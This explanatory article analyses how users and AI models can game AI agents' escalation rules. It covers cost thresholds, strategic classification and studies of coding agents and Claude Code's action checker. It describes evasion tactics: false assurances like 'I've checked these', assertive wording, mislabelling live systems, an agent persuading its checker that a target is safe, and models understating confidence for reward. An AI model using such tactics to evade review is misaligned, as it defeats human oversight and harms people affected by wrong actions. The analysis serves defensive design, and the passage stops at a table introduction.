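# Gaming the deferral rule when AI escalation thresholds become known to users and models

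## What an ask-for-help rule is and what keeps it valid

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, edit files or send messages. Most agents can also stop and involve a person, and an agent's deferral rule determines when it does so. The rule may be a line in the agent's instructions, a numerical cut-off, a second model that checks each action, or a habit the model picked up in training. Developers tune these rules on requests from people who had no reason to think about them. Later, users find out what makes the agent stop, and some reword their requests or change their settings in response. Models can also learn in training which situations lead to questions or oversight.

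Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a user told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and copies may sit on the user's own machine or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies, but the request was unclear. Asking "which ones?" would have taken a few seconds. But users would gain little from delegating to an agent that asked about every loosely worded request.

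An agent asks a clarifying question, such as "Which ones?", when a request is ambiguous or incomplete and it needs more information from the user. A permission prompt comes later, when the agent has chosen a specific action and asks for a yes or no before taking it. Escalation hands the whole decision to a person, who may be the user or a reviewer the user never meets. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns, the agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to get approval for an action in 11%.

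According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have, by default since August 2026, used a classifier to review actions instead of asking the user for permission. The software also follows a very simple deferral rule, which is to go back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

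### Where the threshold comes from

How sure should an agent be before it acts? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, answer this with two costs. Deferring costs c_l, the time and effort of the person who has to answer. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, where c_w is larger than c_l. If p is the agent's chance of being right, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, while deferring costs c_l for certain. The agent should defer when

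c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time and a wrong action wastes four. The threshold is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An agent that is 60% likely to be right should ask, because acting has an expected loss of 1.6 minutes. At 90% the expected loss is 0.4 minutes, so it should act. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If deleting the wrong branches would waste four hours of a colleague's time, a one-minute question is worth asking until the agent is about 99.6% sure.

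The formula is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. The rule, now called Chow's rule, sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for declining at c, and classifies only when the most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. Here c corresponds to c_l/c_w. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes with c = 0.2, where the system answers "yes" above 80%, answers "no" below 20%, and declines in between. Whether the true probability is 88% or 96% makes no difference, since both are above 80%. Someone trying to game the rule can therefore change the outcome by shifting the probability slightly near a threshold, while a large shift far from one may have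 no effect.

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for deferring, so it ignores how well the person would handle the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed fixing this with learning to defer, which trains the system on the accuracy of the model and the person together. In their example, a model is bad at spotting melanomas that lack pigment, so its confidence alone would suggest passing those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer anyway. They also proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every input.

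*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) starts from the simplest version of the rule, which defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for asking, so the model defers if its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least that penalty. In the notation above, if the person is right with probability q, the threshold changes from 1 − c_l/c_w to q − c_l/c_w. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time and the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for a question, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%.

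The correction can be far larger for permission prompts. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. They stopped it 13.6% of the time. If reviewers approve every harmless action and catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, a prompt removes only 13.6% of the expected damage. If an error is four times as bad as a prompt, no prompt is worth showing, however unsure the agent is; the error has to be more than seven times as bad. At a hundred to one, the agent should ask when its confidence is below about 93%, compared with 99% if the reviewer were perfect. The testers were working in a mock environment on code that was not theirs, so real users may do better. Still, a threshold that assumes a careful reviewer is probably too high for these prompts.

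### What has to hold for the rule to work

The derivation uses p, the true chance of being right, but the agent has only an estimate of it. The first condition for a valid rule is therefore calibration, meaning that the agent should be right in about 80% of the cases where it puts its chance at 80%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show how a biased estimate shifts the threshold. If the estimate runs 15 points too high, a nominal threshold of 75% becomes a real threshold of 60%, and the agent acts on cases with a true chance between 60% and 75% when it should have asked. If the estimate runs too low, the agent asks when it should have acted. Expected loss rises with the size of the bias in both directions.

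Language models do not meet this condition well. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and task condition. The models' implicit thresholds also varied widely. Averages can hide the problem. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy estimate was 80% overall, close to the actual 78%, but on individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

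A developer who distrusts the estimates can set the threshold from observed errors instead. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), says roughly that Chow's rule is optimal for true probabilities, but that when the scores are estimates, it is better to set the threshold from the classifier's error rates on data. This is sensible advice, but it makes the rule depend more on the data.

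The costs also have to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that they are known and fixed, which is a strong assumption for a general-purpose agent and one they list among the limits of their work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible, so a single cost figure will be much too high for most actions and much too low for a few. An agent can also misjudge the cost of an individual action. Anthropic's account of Claude Code's automated checks gives the example of an agent that thinks a resource is only for testing when other people share it.

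The third condition is that the cases the agent meets in use resemble those on which the developer tuned the rule. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this for glaucoma diagnosis from eye images in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*. They compared two systems that had learned when to defer with five that applied a cut-off to a separate measure of uncertainty, then added noise and blur to the test images. The learned rules performed poorly on the altered images, and on noisy ones, one of them consistently deferred cases the classifier had right and kept cases it had wrong. Even on clean images, that system mostly deferred those that showed glaucoma, whether or not the classifier had them right. The best of the uncertainty measures performed better, though none of the systems classified acceptably on photographs from a camera absent from the training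 data. The study covers one dataset and two learned methods, so it does not establish that learned rules are always more fragile. The glaucoma shortcut is worrying because people can game a rule that responds to a stand-in for difficulty by manipulating that stand-in.

Unlike noise or blur, changes that users make on purpose tend to land where the rule is weakest. Before anyone adapts, "I've checked these, go ahead" may be decent evidence that a deletion is safe, because mostly people who had checked would bother to write it. Once users learn that the sentence prevents questions, people who haven't checked write it too. The requests then no longer resemble the ones used for tuning, which breaks the third condition. This often breaks the first condition as well, because the agent gives the sentence its old weight and is now overconfident. A filter for unusual inputs will not necessarily help,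 since the sentence still looks ordinary. Strategic classification is the theory of how people respond to a rule they know, and performative prediction deals with rules whose use changes the data they are applied to.

The damage can be hard to notice because the record holds verified answers for only some cases, a problem known as selective labels. Mou and colleagues point out that in their own system, the person's correctness can be observed only on deferred cases. A request that a user has worded to avoid deferral never reaches a person, so it may never be recorded as a mistake.

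### How a rule becomes known

Sometimes the developer publishes the rule. Claude Code has a command that prints its checker's default rules in full, and Anthropic recommends that users who want their own rules edit this list. Researchers publish rules as well. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the instruction telling its agents to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous or lacks key details.

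Users who never read any of this can still learn the rule by trial and error, because each prompt reveals one thing that triggers it. Software can also do this for them. The guide *permission prompts* describes an add-on for Claude Code that searches past sessions for safe commands that repeatedly caused prompts, then proposes a list of commands to allow in future. Used as intended, the add-on corrects a rule that triggers too many prompts, but it also shows how easily a user can reconstruct a rule from its behaviour.

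Models learn the rule through training. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) teach a model when to ask by giving it a bonus or penalty at the end of a conversation, depending on whether the request was labelled "ambiguous". DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model on worked examples of the cost calculation, and it then chose correctly on all test cases from a domain it had never trained on. But those test cases stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. When the researchers removed that statement in two of the training domains, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was trying to avoid escalation, but a model that was trying to could do so by making up the figure.

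### Gaming and honest clarification

Gaming means changing a rule's inputs without changing the facts they are meant to track. It can make the agent ask less or more often, and the cost formula can be used to predict roughly who will want which. A user who bears the whole burden of an interruption and none of the harm from an error would like the agent never to ask. Such a user might claim to have checked the branches, or call a live database a test copy, which lowers the agent's estimate of the harm an error would do rather than raising its confidence. Models can also push toward less asking. Anthropic hides the agent's own prose from Claude Code's checker because the agent might otherwise persuade the checker that "this target is definitely agent-owned".

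Some users want the system to defer. *Learning with Rejection* gives the cost of routing a call from an automated phone line to a customer representative as an everyday example of the cost of deferring, and a caller who would rather talk to a person has a reason to be unclear. The system's low confidence may then be accurate, because it can't tell what the caller wants, so the rule can fail even when the system is well calibrated. A model that loses reward for mistakes but not for questions has a similar incentive. When c_l, the penalty for asking, is zero, the model's threshold is 100% and it loses no reward by understating its confidence.

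Needless deferrals do more harm than wasting reviewers' time. Some systems cap the share of cases that may go to a person. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) includes this cap in its formulation because people's time is limited. When the cap is binding, a case that someone has persuaded the system to defer takes the place of another. A high volume of deferrals may also wear reviewers down. In the study of paid testers, the share of dangerous commands they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

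A good ask-for-help rule should lead the agent to ask fewer questions when the user honestly clarifies a request. If the user writes "delete the local branches I merged before June and leave the server alone", the agent asks less because it is now more likely to be right. Both p and the agent's estimate of p have gone up, whereas gaming changes only the estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) builds this in by having the agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and help it use its tools.

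Current agents often miss details that should determine whether they act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single element, such as one name in the request or one field in a file, so that the agent should act on one version and refuse or ask on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% of pairs right. The best of 17 models got 59.5% right. An agent may therefore still ask for help after the user has supplied the missing fact, which gives even honest users a reason to look for wording that is more likely than the truth to make it act.

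Honest statements and gaming are also difficult to tell apart from the text, because one user may write "I've checked these" truthfully and another may write it to game the rule. Claude Code's checker makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. It is instructed to treat anything the user has not asked for as unauthorised, yet it let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but then accepted something that only resembled consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history.

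## What a user who knows the threshold will do

An agent that can't tell a true "I've checked these" from a false one is in trouble only if the false one is easy and safe to write. The effort, time or risk involved in changing a rule's inputs is called the manipulation cost. Much of strategic classification is about how this cost affects people's responses.

### The designer moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury, the designer, publishes a rule that accepts some inputs and rejects others. Contestant reads the rule and may then change the input. Both players know what each change would require. Jury wants decisions that are correct for the original input, while Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much effort or money. Because Jury commits first, it can work out Contestant's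 response in advance and choose the rule accordingly.

Contestant's best response is to do nothing if the rule already accepts the input. Otherwise, Contestant finds the accepted input that takes the least effort to switch to, and switches if acceptance is worth more than that effort.

Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict how well a child will do. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants families that own more than 100 books, each extra book costs one unit, and a place is worth 50. If the school sets the bar at 100, any family with more than 50 books will buy enough to get in. If it sets the bar at 150, only families that already own more than 100 will find it worthwhile to reach it, so the school's decisions are correct again. But a family with 110 books now has to buy 40 that nobody will read.

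To set the bar at 150, the school has to know what books cost and what a place is worth. Hardt and colleagues give efficient, near-optimal methods for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the value of the new position minus that of the old one, as with books. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can easily change some features of a message, but removing a link to malware defeats the message's purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimate was only roughly right.

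Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that publishing a rule seriously increases harmful gaming only under four conditions. The rule must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure, people must be able to change that stand-in, they must gain more than they lose by changing it, and the change must not make them any more deserving. A rule that relies on the user saying "I've checked these" meets all four conditions when the user hasn't checked. A rule based on whether the main project already contains a branch's changes would work better, because the user could change that only by merging the branch, which also makes deleting it safer.

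### Adding the option to defer

Jury can only accept or reject. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, let the designer defer as well. A user whose true features are x and who presents z instead receives

U(z | x) = f(z) · r(z) − γ · dist(z, x).

Here f(z) is 1 if the classifier's answer is yes, and r(z) is 1 if the system acts on its answer and 0 if it defers. The user gains 1 from a yes that the system acts on, and nothing from a refusal or a deferral. The last term is the manipulation cost, which grows with the distance between x and z at a rate set by γ. The designer loses up to 1 for a wrong decision and c for each deferral. Users in this model can change only how they look to the system, so it leaves out users who respond to the rule by actually checking the branches.

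The user's best response is to move just past the edge of the deferral region, to the nearest point where the system will act on a yes, if this costs no more than the prize of 1. Otherwise, the user stays put.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that optimal deferral never leaves the designer worse off. The designer could always choose never to defer, which restores the original game, so the best rule with the option to defer can't do worse than the best rule without it. This guarantee is weak, and it doesn't cover a developer who tuned the threshold on requests from before anyone was gaming it.

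They also show that the designer needs to change the deferral rule only where the classifier predicts yes. Nobody makes an effort to get a no, so the rule that was best for honest users is still optimal where the classifier predicts no.

Their remaining theorem applies to classifiers that accept the more promising cases. It shows that a designer who expects gaming should not limit deferral to only some of the cases they would defer on if users were honest. It does not settle whether the designer should defer on more cases or on different ones. In their simulations, the best threshold was consistently higher with gaming than without it. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) reports a compatible result from simulations of repeated decisions, in which users who never improved their true qualifications rose furthest under the deferral rule that was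 most tolerant near the decision boundary.

A one-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Each user has a true score x, spread evenly between −2 and 2, and is qualified if x is above zero. The classifier outputs yes for scores of zero or above. The system defers whenever the score it receives is less than T from zero, where T represents the escalation threshold. Manipulation cost is γ times the square of the distance moved, so a user will move at most K = 1/√γ.

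With K = 1 and no deferral, users between −1 and 0 move up to 0 and the system accepts them. They make up a quarter of all users, so the designer loses 0.25. Gaming causes all of this loss, which would be zero if users were honest.

If the designer can now defer at a loss of 0.3 per deferral, the best T is 1. Qualified users between 0 and 1 move up to 1 and correctly get a yes. Unqualified users between −1 and 0 would have to move more than 1, so they stay where they are and the system defers on them. The loss is a quarter of 0.3, or 0.075, and no unqualified user gets a yes.

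If the loss from a deferral is 0.6, the best T falls to 0.5. Everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 moves to 0.5, including unqualified users who make up an eighth of all users, and the designer loses 0.125. Nobody ends up in the deferral region, but deferral still halves the loss because it makes a yes harder to get. A developer who judged the rule by how often it deferred would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

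Deferral can also increase total gaming. With K = 3 and a deferral cost of 0.3, the best T is 2, the top of the scale, and users between −1 and 0 can still reach it. Only half of the unqualified users move, compared with all of them without deferral, but each moves two to three units instead of at most two. In the table, movement is the distance covered by unqualified users, averaged over the whole population.

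| K | Deferral cost | Best T | Loss without deferral | Loss with deferral | Unqualified movement without deferral | Unqualified movement with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Once K exceeds 4, every user can reach every threshold and the designer loses 0.5 whatever T is. The simulations, which add noise to the labels, show a similar pattern. Deferral barely reduced the harm from gaming when gaming was very easy. It helped a lot when gaming was difficult but feasible, and helped less again once almost no one could game.

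### Honest users pay too

In the first case with deferral, half of the qualified users have to inflate their scores to get an answer they already deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the average cost of this inflation over all qualified people the social burden. Alkarmi and colleagues do not calculate it, but it follows from their formulas. With K = 1 and no deferral, the burden is zero. When deferral costs the designer 0.6, the burden is about 2% of the prize. Halving the deferral cost to 0.3 makes the burden eight times as large, about 17% of the prize.

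Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for rules that only accept or reject. They show that if looking more qualified always takes more effort the further one goes, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the naive rule also puts a higher burden on qualified people. The most accurate rule is the most burdensome one worth considering, and they argue that designers should often choose a rule between it and the naive one. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and illustrate this with US credit scores. With AI agents, it might fall more heavily on new users who haven't yet learned which phrases work, though that is a guess.

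A designer who looks only at errors would miss the time that careful users spend finding wording that satisfies the agent. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that strategic behaviour hurts the designer only on unqualified cases. When a qualified user games the rule and gets a yes, the decision is correct and the recorded loss is zero. Cofone and Strandburg don't count this as gaming, because the user is correcting the system's mistake.

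The example also makes deferral look better than it is, because it fixes the classifier's cut-off at zero. A designer who could move the cut-off might accept only users at 1 or above and never defer. With K = 1, every qualified user would climb to 1, no unqualified user could follow, and the loss would be zero instead of 0.075. With K = 3, a cut-off at 2 would give a loss of 0.25 instead of 0.325. Qualified users climb to the same bar with or without deferral. The example therefore shows that deferral helps a designer who cannot change a poor classifier, a fairly common position, but not that deferral is the best defence against gaming.

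### How well this fits an AI agent

In this model, a deferral is worth nothing to the user. That assumption fits malware sent to a human analyst, but not a coding agent's question, which may delay the user by only a minute before the work goes ahead.

The following extension is not in the paper, but it changes the payoff only slightly. Suppose a question reduces the user's prize by a fraction d. Avoiding the question is then worth d instead of 1, so a user will move only if γ(T − x)² is less than d. The user's reach shrinks from K to K√d. If a question takes one minute and the task is worth 25 minutes to the user, d is 4% and the reach is a fifth of K. A user with K = 5, who could otherwise get past any threshold in the example, can now justify moving only 1. Developers can therefore reduce gaming by keeping questions short, but because of the square root, cutting the delay to a quarter only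 halves the reach.

How much a user loses when a request goes to review depends on who reviews it. Users who get their own permission prompts can approve them and lose only the delay, but an independent reviewer might stop some requests altogether. If the reviewer stops a share q of unjustified requests, a user who sends one to review loses q + (1 − q)d on average. With q at 50% and d at 4%, the average loss is 52% of the prize, and the reach is 0.72K. An honest user whose request the reviewer would approve still loses only 4%. Under independent review, the users whose requests would be stopped therefore have the strongest reason to game the rule.

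Once a deferral has some value, some users will also want one. Alkarmi and colleagues leave out such users because nobody in their model gains by entering the deferral region. But if a question usually leads to approval, a user who expects a refusal gains by looking uncertain enough to be asked. The argument for leaving the rule unchanged among the classifier's "no" cases then fails, since it depended on no user in those cases changing their behavior. Optimal deferral still can't hurt the designer, who can always choose never to defer.

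A larger difference is that a user of an agent often shares the designer's wish to avoid mistakes. An unqualified applicant wants the loan regardless, but few people want an agent to delete the wrong branches. Chow's rule shows roughly when the user and designer disagree. With a one-minute question, the threshold was 75% when an error wasted four minutes and about 99.6% when it wasted four hours of a colleague's time. A user who would lose only the four minutes has a reason to game the rule when the agent's confidence lies between those thresholds. If the user bore all the losses from an error, the thresholds would be the same and a well-set rule would give the user no reason to game it, at least if the user and the agent agreed on the chance of a mistake. Strategic classification therefore probably overestimates gaming on private tasks and fits better when errors harm other people.

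Distance is also an awkward measure for text. A quadratic cost function makes a large change in the agent's estimate much harder to produce than a small one, yet a single short sentence might move the estimate from 60% to 95%. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that may suit wording better. It replaces costs with a graph in which each point is a possible input, with arrows to every other input the same person could present. Users' manipulation power is then k, the largest number of alternatives open to anyone.

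Cohen and colleagues find that a learnable problem remains learnable under gaming as long as k is limited, but learning can be much slower. If users arrive one at a time and the designer sees each original input first, the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of k. If the designer has to choose the rule first and sees only the manipulated input, mistakes can grow in proportion to k. Agent developers are usually in the second, worse position because they receive the request as the user chose to word it, and there are a great many ways to word a request, so k is large. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the designer learns the right answer after every case, but because of selective labels, a developer often learns it only for the cases that the agent deferred.

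### People do not calculate perfectly

All these models assume that users work out the best response and carry it out. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested this assumption on 100 people in the United States. Participants had ten hours to divide between parts of a relative's college application, such as the résumé and the interview. They saw a chart with the exact weight the algorithm gave each part, and they knew how many points each hour would add.

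With two parts of similar weight, 21 of 27 people found the best way to divide their time, but only 1 of 24 did with four parts of unequal weight. On average, the second group gave the most important part about four hours too few, and 18 of them spent time on the least important part, which was never worth doing. So a user may read a published rule in full and still respond to it badly. But these people had one attempt and no feedback, while a coding agent's user may see dozens of prompts a day and can learn from each one.

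Ebrahimi and colleagues show that users' mistakes don't always help the designer. People who misjudge the weights may overshoot the threshold, fall short of it, or give up when they could have met it. If more qualified people than unqualified people fall short, the designer does worse than with users who calculate perfectly.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, account for such mistakes in the design of their classifier. They draw three of these from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk: people weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overrate small probabilities. A designer who ignores these habits can defend too much against manipulation that never comes, or too little against users who manipulate more than expected.

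Both failures occur in the one-dimensional example. The designer sets T at 1, expecting K = 1 and a deferral cost of 0.3. If nobody games the rule, the system defers on half of all users and loses 0.15, whereas never deferring would lose nothing. If users can move 1.5, the loss is 0.1625, compared with 0.1125 at the right threshold.

In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, classifiers built for perfectly rational users lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when applied to users with these biases. Their method did better with biased users on all six datasets. But the users were simulated, with biases drawn from the same theory as the method, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much the method would help with real people. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) lists capturing true human responses and testing on real people as future work.

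Users can also get help with the calculation from a language model. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to advise 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings, including hiring and law school admission. The models never saw the decision rule. In most settings, people who followed their advice raised their scores about as much as the theoretical best response would have. In hiring, GPT-5's advice raised the average score by 0.31, compared with 0.27 for the theoretical best response.

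Loan approval was the clear exception, where the theoretical response raised scores by 0.095 and the models' advice raised them by at most 0.010. Most of the effort in the theoretical response went into changing the number of property loans, which raised the score without making anyone more likely to repay, while GPT-5's advice put almost no effort there. The advice therefore fell short in the one setting where success depended almost entirely on gaming. One setting is weak evidence, and the models are more than a year old. A user who asks a current model how to stop an agent's questions may well get better advice, particularly if the model can try out wordings on the agent.

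Other users will copy whatever worked for someone else. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) describes earlier models in which the harm to classification fell as more people relied on imitation. That may not hold when users copy wording, because a copied sentence works as well as the original.

People also respond to rules they have only imagined. *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, from the University of St. Gallen, describes twelve studies with 13,342 participants in which Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse examined how people present themselves in job applications. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, where Klesse works, those who believed an AI was assessing them played up their analytical abilities and played down intuition and emotion. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026)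 reports the researchers' explanation that people commonly assume machines are purely rational. This assumption affects their behaviour whether or not the particular system rewards analytical traits. If the same is true of AI agents, users will reword their requests to suit whatever they believe makes an agent ask, and the requests will drift away from the data used for tuning even if nobody has discovered the actual threshold.

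## How the wording of a request changes whether an agent asks

A user can change whether an agent asks by rewording the request, because the agent uses the wording to estimate how many ways the task can be read, how likely it is to get the task right, and what the user has authorised. "Clean up old branches" leaves all three unclear. If the user instead writes "Delete the merged branches on my laptop, I've checked them", the request appears to settle them, even if the user has checked nothing.

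A confident tone can also raise apparent certainty without adding a fact. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which a note in the prompt pushed a model towards a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Assertive rather than hedged phrasing raised the error rate by 16 percentage points, or by 27 if the note also gave a reason. Signing the note as the session organiser or a professor, instead of another participant, added about 10 points without a reason and 25 with one. The experiment used one model and counted wrong answers, not questions to the user, so it is only indirect evidence about when an agent asks. A firm tone is weak evidence of knowledge when people are sincere, but it is easy to fake.

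### How a stated accuracy changes escalation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose cost formula sets the escalation threshold, provide the most direct evidence on how models weigh such claims. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks came from records of human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person rated higher. They used a fifth set, on dilemmas for driverless cars, as a robustness check.

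Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. The case usually came with a sentence about how accurate a simple rule was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, though for several the decline was uneven. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so the line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the rule is always right. Neither size nor family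 predicted the threshold. A claim of 80% accuracy would therefore lead some models to act most of the time, while others would still usually escalate.

To infer how accurate the models assumed they were, the researchers removed the sentence and found the stated accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. They used this method to calculate the 66% rate of overconfidence mentioned earlier. The models' average estimates ran from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that removing the sentence affects escalation only through confidence, which may not be quite true. Overconfidence didn't always lead to rash action. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy and still escalated heavily.

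The researchers then added the sentence "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating," which makes 75% the right threshold. They also tried letting the models reason for longer. The table gives the share of decisions to act or escalate that were correct at that threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost sentence | 63.9% | 75.8% |
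| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen better at predicting, but Qwen also escalated less and so acted too often. The cost sentence had almost no effect until Qwen could reason about it. More reasoning seems to make a model respond more strongly to the costs stated in the prompt, which is useful when they are true.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-9B to nearly 100% correct decisions, but this fell to about 84% when the accuracy wasn't stated. The 84% understates the problem because it averages over six cost ratios, some so extreme that almost any plausible accuracy leads to the same decision. When errors cost four times as much as escalation, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time because the accuracy figures it made up were too high.

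DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not test users who game the rule, and the accuracy figures in their prompts were genuine. A user could probably steer an agent with a false figure, since the models had only the sentence stating it to go by, but this is an inference. It may not work on every task, since most models escalated about as often with the sentence as without it on the driving dilemmas.

### What a 15-point shift costs

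If an estimate is 15 points too high, as in the earlier example, a 75% threshold works like a 60% one. Suppose a user causes this error by writing "I've checked these, go ahead" without having checked the branches. The penalty is 1 for asking a question and 4 for a wrong action.

If a deletion has a 65% chance of being correct but the agent estimates 80% and goes ahead, the expected loss is (1 − 0.65) × 4 = 1.4, compared with 1 for asking. If the user really had checked, and checking had raised the true chance to 80%, the expected loss from acting would have been 0.8, and the agent would have been right not to ask.

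With these losses, the average damage is modest. If true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the shift changes the decision in 30% of cases and raises the average loss from 0.75 to 0.84. A shift half as large would do a quarter of the damage, because it would affect half as many cases and the average added loss in each would be half as large.

The same shift does more harm when errors are serious. In the earlier example, where a wrong deletion would waste four hours of a colleague's time, it lowers the threshold for acting without asking from about 99.6% to 84.6%. The agent now goes ahead with a deletion that has a 90% chance of being right, which saves the user a minute but takes an average of 24 minutes from the colleague.

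Fifteen points is an assumption, since nobody has measured how far a sentence like this moves an agent's estimate. It is not excessive, given that Qwen3.5-9B's inferred estimates ranged from 2 points below its actual accuracy to 41 points above it without anyone trying to mislead it.

### Which gaps in a request prompt a question

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the instruction, keeping the software environment and the correct action fixed. They worded each of 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting stale branches, in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they named the target, and whether they placed the job on a contained system or a shared, live one. In a standard access-control model from NIST, the US standards agency, authorisation depends on the same facts (action, object and environment).

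The five combinations of model and coding tool asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. They asked more as the target became less certain, but not steadily more as the intent became vaguer. Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, asked in 30% of runs when the intent was clearest, 63% at the third of four levels and 50% at the vaguest. The researchers' explanation is that an agent missing a target has an obvious question to ask, such as which branch the user means, while vague intent doesn't suggest a definite question.

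Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs where the instruction described a shared or live system compared with 65.5% where it described a contained one. An agent that followed the cost formula would have become much more cautious. The small difference also suggests that a user would have gained little by telling these agents that a live database was a test copy. The same lie would be more useful with agents that were more careful about the stakes.

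Naming a definite target probably works better. It is normally the most helpful thing a user can do. Among runs in which the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the instruction named a unique target, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. But a user can also guess which branch to name, and because the request then looks complete, the agent loses its most natural reason to ask.

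### Telling an agent to ask or to act

A user or developer can also address the deferral rule directly. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents software problems either in full or as summaries with important details removed. They tried three instructions. The neutral one said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check that it had everything it needed before going on, and the strong one said asking was critical to success. A language model that had read the full problem played the user.

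In the table, "missed" is the share of summaries on which the agent failed to ask, and "needless" is the share of full descriptions on which it asked anyway.

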